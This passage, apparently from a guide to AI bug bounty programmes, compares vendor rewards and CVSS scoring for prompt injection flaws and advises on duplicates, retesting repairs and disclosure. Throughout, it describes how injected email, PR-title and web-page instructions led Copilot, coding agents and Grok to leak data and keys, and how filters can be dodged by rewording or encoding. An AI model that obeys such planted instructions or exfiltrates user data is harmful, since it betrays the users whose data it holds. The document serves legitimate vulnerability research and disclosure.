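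Two sentences in the report can cover all this, with the log attached. For the mail assistant, the first might read, "The forwarding rule appeared in 24 of 30 runs with the injected text and in none of 30 control runs, each in a new conversation with default settings." The second would give the dates and the app version. The email and the request should stay exactly the same in every run, unlike the applications in the paired test for changed decisions.

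## Rating severity and setting the reward

Once a vendor accepts a report, it decides how serious the flaw is and how much to pay. Under Microsoft's published amounts, a report of an email that makes a mail assistant create a forwarding rule could earn from $400 to $20,000. The sum depends on whether the victim has to do anything, how complete the report is, and which type of flaw the triager thinks it describes.

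### Microsoft's severity levels

If a prompt injection steals another user's data or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf, Microsoft rates it Critical when the attack needs no user interaction and Important when it needs some, such as one or more clicks. Microsoft's severity table has no entry rated Moderate or Low, but the company uses the table as a guideline and also considers how easy the flaw is to exploit.

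The Copilot programme ties the reward to the severity rating. Microsoft's classification puts prompt injection under inference manipulation, which covers attacks that change a model's response to individual requests without changing the model. For a complete report of this type, Microsoft pays $8,000 if the flaw is Critical, $4,000 if it is Important and $1,000 if it is Moderate. An incomplete report earns a tenth of these amounts. Moderate flaws in Copilot earned nothing until February 2025, when Microsoft's *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program* introduced awards of up to $5,000 for them.

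Suppose the mail assistant is a Copilot product within the programme's scope. A triager would have to make four choices:

1. **Effect.** The rule sends the victim's mail to the attacker and changes a setting that only the victim should control. Either effect is enough for a rating.
2. **Interaction.** The victim asked for a summary of the day's mail. If that counts as user interaction, the flaw is Important, and otherwise it is Critical.
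3. **Completeness.** A report with a reliable, minimal proof of concept earns the full amount.
4. **Type of flaw.** Inference manipulation is the obvious choice, because Microsoft lists prompt injection there.

A complete report pays $8,000 for a Critical flaw and $4,000 for an Important one, while an incomplete report pays $800 or $400. A complete report of an Important flaw pays five times as much as an incomplete report of a Critical one, so a reporter with limited time would do better to work on the proof of concept before arguing about the rating.

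### Google's two reward tables

Until October 2025, Google handled AI reports through its abuse programme, which based rewards on both the probability and the impact of an attack. Google judged impact by privacy violations, financial loss, other harm to users and the number of users at risk. Probability depended on what the attacker needed beforehand, such as access to the victim's device, and on how likely the victim was to discover the attack.

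| | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High probability** | Up to $13,337 | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 |
| **Medium probability** | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 | $100 to $500 |
| **Low probability** | $1,337 | $100 to $500 | Public credit only |

(The odd sums are a joke, since hackers write "leet", short for "elite", as 1337.)

The forwarding rule exposes private mail, including password resets, so its impact on each victim is high. The attacker needs only an email address. The victim sees an ordinary summary, so they have no reason to look for a new rule. If every user's assistant can change mail settings by default, the probability is high too, and the report could earn up to $13,337.

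If users had to switch that permission on, the attack had a prerequisite, which could have lowered the probability to medium. Fewer users would also have been at risk, which could have lowered the impact to medium. The default setting would then have counted twice, reducing the maximum reward from $13,337 to $1,337. The panel had discretion over the final amount and could have corrected for this, but reporters still had good reason to check the default before submitting.

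Google's AI VRP instead sets rewards by the attack's effect and the product's importance. SecurityWeek lists the maximum base rewards for account changes and data theft in three product groups. The flagship group includes AI features in Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications. The standard group includes AI Studio, the coding agent Jules and the other Workspace applications.

| Effect | Flagship | Standard | Other |
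|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to a victim's account or data | $20,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| Theft of sensitive data | $15,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 |

Some other effects earn much less. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* lists a maximum of $5,000 for phishing and model theft, and Particle's *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* lists the same maximum for context manipulation, which presumably covers lasting changes to a victim's AI environment.

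In Gmail, a flagship product, the forwarding rule would earn up to $20,000 if classed as an account change and up to $15,000 if classed as data theft. The panel pays the higher reward. Multipliers for the report's quality and novelty can raise a single payout to $30,000. A planted memory is harder to classify, because it both changes the victim's stored data and manipulates the context in which the assistant works. The maximum reward could be four times higher in one category than in the other.

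These amounts come from the October 2025 launch. The reward changes Google announced in 2026 concerned Chrome and Android, where some individual payouts may fall. SecurityWeek reports that Google still expects to pay more in total than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025.

### Calculating a CVSS score

Vendors also use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores a flaw from 0 to 10. A score of 7.0 to 8.9 is High, and 9.0 or more is Critical. Version 3.1 calculates the base score from eight inputs, and a short code called a vector records the chosen values so that anyone can repeat the calculation.

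In EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), the attacker sent an email to someone whose company used Microsoft 365 Copilot. When the recipient later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents. The injected text in the email then made Copilot put internal data into the address of an image. The recipient's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the data out.

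Microsoft published the vector AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:C/C:H/I:L/A:N:

| Input | Value for EchoLeak | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network: the attacker can be anywhere | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low: the attacker needs no special conditions | 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None: the attacker needs no account | 0.85 |
| User interaction (UI) | None | 0.85 |
| Scope (S) | Changed: the damage extends beyond the vulnerable component | Selects the formula |
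| Confidentiality (C) | High | 0.56 |
| Integrity (I) | Low | 0.22 |
| Availability (A) | None | 0 |

"Scope" here means whether a flaw in one component harms another component with its own security controls, which is different from the scope of a bounty programme.

The first four weights give the exploitability:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

The last three combine into an impact base, *B*:

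*B* = 1 − (1 − 0.56)(1 − 0.22)(1 − 0) = 0.6568

Because the scope has changed, the impact is

7.52 × (*B* − 0.029) − 3.25 × (*B* − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.721 − 0.004 = 4.717.

EchoLeak's score is 1.08 times the sum of its exploitability and impact, or 1.08 × (3.887 + 4.717) = 9.293. CVSS always rounds up to one decimal place, so the final score is 9.3.

The score's decimal place suggests more precision than its inputs have. If Microsoft had decided that the EchoLeak attack needed user interaction, that one change would have lowered the weight for that input to 0.62 and the score to 8.2, which is rated High instead of Critical.

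### Whether asking for a summary is user interaction

CVSS 3.1 counts an attack as needing user interaction if someone other than the attacker has to take part. Analysts usually apply this strictly to conventional web flaws. If an attacker leaves malicious code in a comment on a website, a victim who only opens the page has still interacted. On that reading, the mail assistant's user interacts by asking for a summary, and Microsoft's rating would be Important.

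Microsoft's CVSS vector for EchoLeak records no user interaction, even though the recipient had to use Copilot for the attack to work. This is probably because the recipient didn't have to open the email, click anything in it or mention it, and would have asked Copilot questions about work anyway.

The mail assistant case is close to this precedent because the user asks about the day's mail as a whole and doesn't choose the attacker's message. A reporter can therefore fairly cite EchoLeak to argue for Critical. The argument is weaker if the user has to open the malicious newsletter and ask for a summary of it, since the attacker then depends on the victim choosing that message. It fails if the victim has to follow a link and approve a warning. If the assistant summarises new mail in the background without a request, the attack needs no user interaction.

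Exploiting a flaw in Meta's Muse agent required much more action from the victim. According to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%*, the attacker had to trick a user into asking Muse to process a link to a compromised page, and the user then had to select "allow" on a prompt containing a security notice. Meta first rated the incident SEV-2 and later lowered it to SEV-3, saying it had miscategorised the flaw. It has not said whether the approval step was the reason. Press accounts also differ on how severe a SEV-2 rating is. Asianet Newsable calls it the second-highest level, while The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* calls it the third-highest of five.

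CVSS 4.0, released in 2023, handles ordinary use better because it divides user interaction into passive and active. Passive interaction is limited and involuntary, as when someone comes across the attacker's material while using a service normally. In active interaction, the victim deliberately acts on that material or overrides a protection. A request for the day's mail fits the passive category, and the Muse user's approval looks active. Microsoft's classification has no middle category like passive interaction, so a reporter should list every action the victim takes and say whether it is part of normal use.

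### Other CVSS inputs that fit AI systems poorly

CVSS 3.1 has no input for an attack's success rate. The nearest is attack complexity, where Low means the attacker can expect repeatable success and High means success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. An emailed injection that works in 60% of runs fits neither description well, because the attacker can't control the randomness in the model's output but can send another email. If Microsoft had rated EchoLeak's attack complexity High, the score would have been 7.5 instead of 9.3.

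The attack vector is also hard to rate consistently. The attacker can be remote in both EchoLeak, which leaked data, and CVE-2025-53773, a GitHub Copilot flaw that let injected text run commands, but only EchoLeak was rated as a network attack. The Copilot flaw scored 7.8. It would have scored 8.8 as a network attack, which is still lower than EchoLeak's score, even though an attacker who can run commands can usually read the files too.

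The effect of an injection also depends on the assistant's tools and permissions, so a severity score describes one product in one configuration. The same weakness in the same model might score 9.3 in an assistant with access to company documents and close to zero in one that can only answer its user.

For the mail assistant, network access, low complexity and no required privileges are reasonable choices. Confidentiality is High because the attacker receives all new mail. Integrity is Low if the attacker changes only one setting, and the attack doesn't affect availability. The remaining metrics are user interaction and scope. Scope has changed if the assistant and the mail service have separate security controls, but not if the vendor treats them as one system.

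| | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| **The request counts as interaction** | 7.1 | 8.2 |
| **The request does not count** | 8.2 | 9.3 |

Two careful analysts could therefore agree on every fact and still reach scores more than two points apart. A report should give the full vector and a sentence explaining each debatable choice, because a triager can't check a score of 9.3 on its own.

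### One effect, several prices

Microsoft's awards depend on the type of flaw as well as its severity. These are the amounts for complete reports of five types that could lead to similar harm:

| Type of flaw | Critical | Important |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Command injection | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Improper access control | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Information disclosure | $12,000 | $6,000 |
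| Inference manipulation | $8,000 | $4,000 |

An attacker who reads a victim's mail does the same damage however the flaw is classified. The labels also overlap easily, as in Microsoft's record of EchoLeak. Its title calls the flaw "information disclosure", its description attributes it to "AI command injection", and the bounty classification would place it under inference manipulation. EchoLeak affected Microsoft's product for work accounts, so the consumer Copilot amounts did not apply. A similar flaw in the consumer product would earn $12,000, $20,000 or $8,000 under those three labels, respectively.

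Microsoft doesn't explain the differences. The type of flaw may roughly indicate how much worse it could get. Someone who can run code on a company's server may be able to reach many customers' data, well beyond what the reporter demonstrated. An injection into an assistant usually has only the permissions of the user it deceives, and the attacker has to deceive each victim separately. Microsoft is at least consistent in paying the same for inference manipulation as for cross-site request forgery, the older attack to which Rehberger likens injected tool calls.

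The forecast is less useful when the report already shows the full effect. If an injection makes Copilot run an attacker's code on a server that other customers share, the model is only the delivery route, and the reporter can reasonably ask for the code injection award. Microsoft pays the highest award a submission qualifies for. The reporter must prove that the code ran, because Microsoft excludes cases where a model only simulates running it. One way is to have the code fetch an unpredictable value from the reporter's own server and send it back.

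The forwarding rule could plausibly be classed as improper access control instead if the mail service lets the assistant change a sensitive setting without the confirmation a person would need. The case for that label is weak if the service applies the same check to everyone and the assistant passes it. A reporter can describe the missing check and let the triager choose the label, since exaggerating the vulnerability type may only give Microsoft a reason to doubt the rest of the report.

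Meta has also set rewards according to an attack's effect. A version of its *Payout guidelines* from before the launch of Muse offers up to $5,000 for "prompt smuggling", up to $20,000 for triggering privileged actions and changing sensitive data, and up to $130,000 for access to users' private content. Under these guidelines, a reporter who shows only that hidden text reaches the model could earn far less than one who uses the attack to reach a test user's private data.

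### Meta's awards for Muse

Meta has since offered up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single user, according to eWEEK. In its disclosure of 2 November 2026, it said that the Muse programme had paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings. It described five of them:

| Finding | Award |
|---|---|
| A login flaw that exposed conversations and access tokens on test machines | $300,000 |
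| A web page that imitated messages from Muse's browsing tool and made the agent take actions its safeguards should have blocked | $90,000 |
| Specially formatted text that got one-time passcodes past a filter meant to remove them from emails | $90,000 |
| A malicious Android app that could load an attacker's page into a privileged part of the Muse app | $50,000 |
| Misuse of the Mac app's update mechanism by someone with access to the computer | $1,000 |

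The average award is $18,750, but the largest accounts for a quarter of the money. The five disclosed awards add up to $531,000, which leaves an average of about $11,000 for the other 59 findings. That is still about twice Meta's overall average for 2025, which was about $5,000. Meta (2025) reports paying more than $4 million for almost 800 valid reports that year. About 10% of Muse submissions were valid, compared with 6% of the 13,000 that Meta received across all its products in 2025.

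The largest award was for an ordinary authentication error, in which a server trusted information that outsiders could supply. The $90,000 award for injection was less than a third as large. The authentication error let the researcher read other people's conversations and tokens directly, without having to deceive an agent, so the difference doesn't show that Meta undervalues injection.

Meta also had unusual reasons to be generous. Muse can shop, send email and make payments, and it was downloaded about 2.8 million times in its first two weeks. The researcher found the login flaw about four months before the launch, when it exposed only the machines of Meta's employees and engineers. Meta paid $300,000 to learn about the flaw at that stage, but it could have cost the company much more after millions of people had connected their accounts.

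### "Comment and Control"

Researchers who made coding agents reveal access keys received far smaller awards. Aonan Guan discovered the attack, named it "Comment and Control", and tested it with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. It worked against tools from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

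The tools run automatically on GitHub, where developers store and discuss code. When someone proposes a change or reports a problem, a workflow starts an agent and gives it the title and comments to read. Techzine reports that Guan put an instruction in the title of a proposed change. Anthropic's tool followed it and published its own access keys as "findings" in a comment. In a similar attack, Google's agent posted its key publicly. Submitting the proposal was enough to start the agent, so the project's owner did not have to click anything.

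BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat* gives the dates and awards:

| Product | Reported | Award | Date of award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | 17 October 2025 | $100 | 25 November 2025 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | 29 October 2025 | $1,337 | 20 January 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | 8 February 2026 | $500 | 4 March 2026 |

Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4 on the CVSS scale, higher than EchoLeak's score, and paid the least. According to ThreatCluster, Anthropic explained that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". GitHub first closed the report about its flaw as a known issue that posed no significant security risk. According to Tenki, GitHub reopened the case only after Guan used the product's code to show that the company had tried to keep the keys away from the agent.

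The attack could not reach every project. *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* notes that the danger depends on who can trigger the agent and whether the workflow gives it secrets. That may explain why a vendor would pay less than the CVSS score suggests, since the base score assumes that the attacker has found a vulnerable installation, but it is a poor explanation for paying only $100 for a flaw rated 9.4.

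Microsoft, which owns GitHub, would rate an injection that steals a user's data without interaction as Critical and pay $8,000 for one in Copilot. The difference is allowed because GitHub runs its own programme with its own rewards. A reporter can therefore tell little about payment from a severity rating without knowing which programme will apply it.

### OpenAI's increase in November 2026

OpenAI raised the rewards in its Security Bug Bounty on 2 November 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that the middle of the range rose to more than four times its old level, averaged over medium, high and critical flaws. A critical flaw in ChatGPT, Codex or the API can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. The limit for exceptional cases stayed at $100,000.

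The rest of the headline figure comes from bonuses. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* explains that OpenAI multiplies the base by 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature and by 1.15 for a high-quality report, with a further bonus for researchers at a high level of its loyalty scheme. The published total of $171,925 implies that the loyalty multiplier in this example is also 1.15:

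$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

The same multipliers turn $30,000 into $51,577. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* gives the same total in an example where the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account in one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577. A newcomer who reports the same flaw in an old feature would get much less. OpenAI treats this attack as critical even though it needs a click, which would reduce the rating to Important on Microsoft's scale for injections.

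The increase would probably not apply to a report of the forwarding-rule attack on an OpenAI agent, because the report would fall under the separate Safety Bug Bounty described in Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). That programme pays up to $7,500 for consistently reproducible, high-severity issues reported with clear recommendations for a fix, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. If the injection also bypasses the permissions the user granted, the reporter should say so prominently, because that could move the report to the better-paid security programme.

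### Whether vendors underpay for injection

Vendors' maximum rewards for the forwarding-rule attack vary too much for "underpaid" to describe the whole market. The amounts below assume that each vendor runs the assistant, accepts the report and gives the attack the highest rating that its usual category for injection allows.

| Vendor | Maximum for the forwarding-rule attack |
|---|---|
| Microsoft (Copilot) | $8,000 |
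| OpenAI (Safety Bug Bounty) | $7,500 |
| Google (AI VRP, flagship product) | $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers |
| Meta (Muse) | $130,000 |

Critics of low awards have the strongest case when the vendor accepts that an injection does serious harm. A stolen access key is equally useful to a thief whether it leaked through an injection or a programming error. Low awards may also discourage skilled researchers from testing the products, although it's impossible to tell from the amounts alone how many have stopped.

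Vendors have several reasons to pay less for prompt injection reports. They already know that models can follow instructions in untrusted text, so they may learn very little from another demonstration of this weakness. Rewording an attack can also take little effort. If each new wording earned as much as a new login flaw, researchers could submit variants faster than engineers could deal with them.

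AI has added to the number of weak reports. Clubic reports that curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, ended its bounty programme in January 2026 after a rise in unreliable submissions, many of them generated with AI. The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards flaws found in open-source software, also paused new reports because of an influx of AI-assisted research. High rewards would probably attract more weak reports, but a vendor can discourage them without paying less for good ones. Microsoft does this by paying ten times as much for complete reports as for incomplete ones, and OpenAI does it by paying a bonus for a reliable proof of concept.

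The claim that an injection taught the vendor nothing is also hard to believe if the vendor then changes its product, as all three companies did after Guan's reports. Anthropic already knew that its tool could be vulnerable in principle, but Guan showed that someone with no special access could use a proposal's title to obtain working keys. A vendor could reasonably pay little for a second title that exploits the same gap, but paying $100 for the first, after rating the flaw 9.4, undervalues both the harm and the information.

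Microsoft's lower reward for inference manipulation is easier to defend, because an injection that compromises one mailbox at a time does less damage than code running on a shared server. OpenAI's lower reward is harder to justify for attacks on its agents. An injection that silently forwards a victim's mail could let the attacker reset passwords and take over several accounts, but OpenAI would pay at most $7,500 for it, a quarter of its highest base reward for a critical flaw in ChatGPT.

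## Duplicates, known issues, repairs and public disclosure

A researcher can prove a serious flaw and still earn nothing because someone else reported it first. Google calls this rule "first reporter wins". It is hard to apply to prompt injection because a single missing check in a mail assistant can allow thousands of differently worded attacks.

### When two reports describe the same flaw

In an invented example, Asha reports on Monday that hidden text in a newsletter makes the mail assistant create a forwarding rule when the user asks for a summary of the day's mail. On Thursday, Ben reports that a differently worded instruction in a calendar invitation's title makes the assistant create the same kind of rule when the user asks about the week's meetings. The vendor could compare any of four things to decide whether these are the same flaw.

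| What the vendor compares | Result | Who earns a reward |
|---|---|---|
| The injected wording | Two flaws | Asha and Ben |
| The entry point, such as an email or an invitation | Two flaws | Asha and Ben |
| The tool that does the damage | One flaw | Asha |
| The general weakness of models | One flaw, which the vendor knew about years ago | Nobody |

If a programme identified duplicates by comparing the wording of attacks, Asha could reword her newsletter 50 times and claim 50 rewards for one missing confirmation step. Comparing the general weakness would be too strict, because only the first person ever to report a prompt injection would get a reward, and nobody else would have a reason to tell the vendor which of its tools lack a check.

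The entry point and the tool are better guides, but either can mislead. If Ben's attack also arrived in a newsletter but deleted the victim's mail, it would have the same entry point as Asha's, but a confirmation step for forwarding rules would not stop the deletion. If the vendor responded to Asha's report only by removing hidden text from emails, Ben's original calendar attack would still work, even though it uses the same tool as hers.

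It is more useful to ask whether the repair for Asha's flaw would also stop Ben's attack. If the vendor requires the user's confirmation before the mail service creates any forwarding rule, both attacks fail and Ben's report is a duplicate. If the vendor only cleans up emails, Ben has found something new. But the vendor chooses the repair, sometimes after reading both reports, so it could choose a broad one because of Ben's report and then call that report a duplicate. It would be fairer to use the repair the vendor had already made or planned when Ben's report arrived. Ben can't see those plans, but he can run his attack again after the vendor announces a fix. If it still works, he has good grounds to ask the vendor to reconsider.

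If the earlier report was vague, the date alone doesn't decide who gets credit. If Asha had shown only that hidden text appears in summaries, her report would not have led an engineer to the forwarding rule. She and Ben should then each get credit for the flaw they described.

Duplicates are also harder to judge when products share a model. In Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, Rehberger writes that he first reported the problem of invisible tag characters when Google's assistant was still called Bard. Google had not fixed it in the model or in the interface products use to reach the model, so every product built on Gemini had the same weakness. A repair in either place would cover them all, and later reports would be duplicates. But if Google leaves each product to clean its own input, each product needs its own repair. A vendor that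 declines to make the shared repair has a weak case for rejecting reports about individual products as duplicates.

### Exclusions for known issues

A vendor can also reject a report because its own staff already knew about the flaw. Google applied this rule to AI products from the start, in its 2023 criteria. Microsoft typically pays nothing for publicly disclosed flaws that someone has already reported to it or that the wider security community knows about. It also excludes vulnerability patterns for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations".

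The exclusion for patterns saves Microsoft from paying repeatedly for reports of the same kind of flaw. If its engineers are already adding confirmation steps to every sensitive tool, they may learn nothing from a fiftieth example of a missing step. However, the Copilot rules don't list the patterns or set a time limit for the investigations. A researcher who can't tell whether a month's work will qualify may test something else, and Microsoft may never hear about a tool that its broad mitigation missed.

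Google published a list of known issues for Antigravity, a coding tool it released on 18 November 2025. Antigravity grew out of Windsurf, another company's product, whose code Google had licensed for about $2.4 billion. Rehberger had reported flaws to Windsurf that May, and he found that Antigravity had inherited several of them. He says Google began to document known issues publicly after researchers started sending in reports. The list had two entries, according to Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025):

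1. Untrusted content can make the agent leak data from the user's files.
2. Untrusted content can make the agent run commands if the user has set the terminal to run some or all commands automatically.

The second entry makes an exception for attacks that work with automatic execution switched off, and reports of those are welcome. Neither entry covers Antigravity's separate browser agent. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes an attack that steals credentials through that agent, so a report of that attack might have counted as new.

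The list can save time for both researchers and Google. deadbits (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs*, describes reporting an injection that triggered tool calls in Antigravity and being told that Google considered it expected behaviour or a known issue. Anyone who had read the list first could have predicted that answer. Because the list is public, it also tells users about the risks.

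Mindgard's experience shows how a vendor can misapply its list of known issues. Mindgard, which tests AI systems for security flaws, found that a malicious project could make Antigravity's agent overwrite a configuration file outside the project. Antigravity then ran the attacker's command every time it started, even after the user had removed and reinstalled it. Mindgard reported this on 19 November. Google closed the report two days later as a known issue, adding that only first reports were in scope. Mindgard objected that its attack worked with automatic execution off, a case in which the list invited reports, and Google reopened the report the same day.

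On 25 November, Mindgard noticed that Google had widened the list without telling the company. The entry on data theft had mentioned only the preview of formatted text, but now covered "multiple vectors". Mindgard says neither version covered its attack, because the attack planted a lasting back door and did not need data theft. Google later filed a bug with the product team but said the flaw did not seem severe enough for a reward, though its panel would make the final decision.

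Mindgard's stronger argument was that its attack got past a setting that Google's list treated as a boundary. It also argued that the attack was not a prompt injection, since Antigravity treats a project's rules file as a trusted source of instructions. This is less convincing because the user never intended to follow a stranger's rules, and a vendor can't make an attack harmless by classifying the attacker's file as trusted.

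That argument worked for Pillar Security, another security company. CyberScoop reports that Pillar found an injection that ran an attacker's code even in Antigravity's Secure Mode, the setting a cautious user would choose. Pillar reported it on 6 January 2026, and Google paid a bounty and patched the flaw on 28 February. Google's list still included the exception for users who had switched off automatic execution when *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (ndevtk, 2026) quoted it in March.

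A reporter should save a dated copy of the known-issues list on the day of submission and run the attack with the strictest settings available. A narrow entry that states its date and the exact settings it covers gives the vendor most of the benefit of a broad one. An entry as broad as "data theft through prompt injection by any means" discourages researchers from looking for leaks, including those engineers could fix in an afternoon.

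### Repairs and how to retest them

Resending the reported email after a repair shows only that this email no longer works. What else the reporter should try depends on the kind of repair.

A vendor can block the reported phrase within hours. This may be worthwhile while engineers work on a better fix, but an attacker only has to rephrase the request to get around it. Retesting means sending the same request in other words and in another language, and if any attempt succeeds, the flaw remains.

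A classifier trained to recognise injected instructions can catch wordings that nobody has reported. To test it, the reporter needs new wordings chosen in advance. If every attempt fails, that does not prove the flaw is fixed, since even 100 failures in a row are compatible with an attack that works 3% of the time. The result applies only to wordings like those in the test. A classifier that inspects text may miss an instruction that the assistant has to decode first, so the retest should include encoded text if the assistant can run code.

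A repair that removes hidden text changes the software that prepares the model's input, and the reporter can test it without an attack. The reporter hides a different invented word in each place where text might survive, such as tag characters, white type, page comments and document metadata, then asks the assistant to list every word in the message. Any invented word in the answer shows that text hidden in that place still reaches the model. A missing word is weaker evidence because the model may have left it out, but the vendor can check the input directly. The reporter should then send the original instruction in visible text to check whether the assistant can still carry out the action without a safeguard.

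If the vendor restricts the tool itself, the reporter can test the fix without guessing at wordings. For example, if the vendor says that the assistant can no longer forward mail to outside addresses, the reporter should sign in as the user and openly ask for a rule that does so. If the software refuses, as it should, injected text can't set up the forwarding through the same tool either. Another tool might still have the same effect. Antigravity's terminal setting controlled the tool that runs commands, but Mindgard's attack used the tool that edits files. Pillar's attack similarly used a tool call that never passed through the check in Secure Mode. For the mail assistant, the reporter should therefore also try filters that copy messages, shared access to the mailbox and any feature that imports settings.

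An open request is also the best way to test a confirmation step. The confirmation box should appear every time, and nothing should change if the user declines or ignores it. The reporter should repeat the test on the phone app and with an instruction that waits for the user's next reply, since Gemini's protection once ended too early. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) recommends that the box show the final values of a request, because an address that looks harmless as a template may contain private data once the assistant fills it in. Some products limit confirmation to the riskiest actions. According to ndevtk, the agent in Microsoft's VS Code editor asks for confirmation before it changes sensitive files.

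An attacker can keep rewording a prompt to get past a filter or classifier, whereas a tool restriction or an enforced confirmation step works whatever the model outputs. Both make the product less convenient, so each retest should include an ordinary task, such as creating a legitimate forwarding rule. If the user can no longer do this, the vendor may soon undo the repair.

Further tuning can bring a flaw back, so a flaw that disappeared after one model update is worth testing again after the next. A reporter who gets past a repair has reason to file a new report, because the vendor's fix stopped the first attack but not the second, and the two therefore need different remedies.

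### Publishing the flaw

Google's disclosure policy is "we buy bugs, not silence". A reporter who wants a reward must give reasonable notice and allow time for a repair before publishing. Google often comments on drafts but doesn't try to control what the reporter publishes. It says the same policy applies to AI products.

The policy is harder to apply when the vendor doesn't plan a repair. If Google closes a report as intended behaviour, the researcher has no repair to wait for, and users may need the warning more than they would if one were coming. Mindgard published on 25 November, four days after Google had reopened its ticket. Publishing then might have put a reward at risk, but when Google replied later that day, it gave severity as the obstacle and did not mention the publication.

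Researchers also differ on how much detail to publish. Mindgard published the instructions it used, while Rehberger withheld his from the Antigravity article and offered advice on safer settings. Withholding them makes more sense while the flaw is unfixed, because people can copy a working injection without understanding it. The vendor should still get the full instructions.

Some flaws disappear without announcement. Adversa AI used encrypted instructions to make Gemini produce content it normally refuses, and found that the attack's success rate fell sharply between June and August 2026. It could not tell whether Google had updated a filter, changed the model or done both. It had not reported the attack to Google, because Google's programme excludes jailbreaks. If a reported flaw disappears like this before a triager tests it, the reporter can lose credit because the triager will be unable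 to reproduce it. Dated recordings and conversation identifiers let the vendor look up the earlier runs.

A CVE identifier is a number in a shared catalogue that gives a flaw a permanent public record and helps administrators find out whether their installed software needs an update. For example, developers using GitHub Copilot in an editor could learn from CVE-2025-53773 that they needed to install Microsoft's August updates. A hosted assistant runs on the vendor's servers, so its users usually have nothing to install. Whether a flaw in a hosted assistant gets an identifier depends largely on the vendor, so the lack of one is little guide to how serious the flaw was. Microsoft assigned identifiers to EchoLeak and to Rehberger's 2026 attack on Copilot, both of which affected hosted services. An identifier is still useful in such cases because a company whose mail passed through the assistant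 can check its records for the period before the repair.

### The Grok case

Adversa AI found a way to make xAI's assistant, Grok, send a user's conversation to an attacker. The user only had to ask Grok to summarise a web page. The page contained the attacker's encrypted instructions and directions for decrypting them, and Grok decrypted them in the isolated environment where it runs code. A filter that read the page would have found the instructions only as ciphertext. Adversa AI thinks Grok was more likely to follow them because they came back as the output of its own code.

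The instructions made Grok collect the user's name, approximate location and subscription level, and all their prompts in the conversation. Grok put these into a web address on the attacker's server and opened it. In the demonstration, Grok did this without showing a warning or asking for confirmation.

Adversa AI reported its attack on Grok to xAI on 3 June 2026, both directly and through xAI's bug bounty programme on HackerOne. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no details and no date for a repair. Adversa AI wrote again on 4 and 10 August and got no reply. The attack still worked on 19 August, 11 weeks after the first report, and Adversa AI published its account the next day without the working text of the attack. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) also reported that Grok was still leaking data when the article appeared.

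Adversa AI sells a product that it says blocks this attack, and it gave no success rate for Grok, so a triager would want to see repeated runs. But unlike most injection reports, this one showed private data reaching the attacker's server after the victim did something ordinary. There was also a precedent at xAI. In *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, Willison quotes a researcher who answered xAI's questions about injection for several weeks in 2024 before the company closed every issue as "Informational", and who published, as Adversa AI did.

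Publishing an unrepaired flaw exposes users to copycat attacks, but staying silent here would have left them unaware of a leak that xAI had known about since June. Publication was reasonable after two further attempts to contact xAI, with the working attack text withheld. As an interim repair, xAI could have made Grok ask before opening a URL that contained the user's data, which would not have required solving prompt injection.

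### Own accounts and legal protection

Reporters should run their tests on accounts they control, to keep other people's data out of the experiment and to show good faith. Microsoft asks researchers to include "MSOBB" in the test account's name where possible, so that its staff can recognise the tests. Text planted on a public page may reach a stranger's assistant, so injection tests also need a private page, a harmless action and an address that only the reporter controls.

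Many programmes offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow their rules. The most detailed count is in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), which covers the policies of 264 AI vendors up to August 2025. Safe-harbour clauses appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI vulnerabilities (about 32 of 48) and in 18% of the others (about 22 of 120). The remaining 96 vendors had no reporting channel, so only about one in five of the 264 vendors offered this protection.

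Even when a vendor makes the promise, it binds only that vendor, not a public prosecutor or another company whose systems a test touches. The other legal terms are often vague. Among policies that did not mention AI, only 36% had a section on legal compliance, and three-quarters of those sections named no particular law.

Research on jailbreaks may have less legal protection than research on injection, because a safe harbour that covers only work within a programme's rules might not cover tests that the programme excludes. Google says its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI makes exceptions for educational and scientific work, among other purposes. Those exceptions help researchers stay within the terms of use, but they are not a promise not to sue. In 2026, Microsoft still sets out its safe harbour in a separate document from the Copilot rules, so a researcher has to read both before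 testing.

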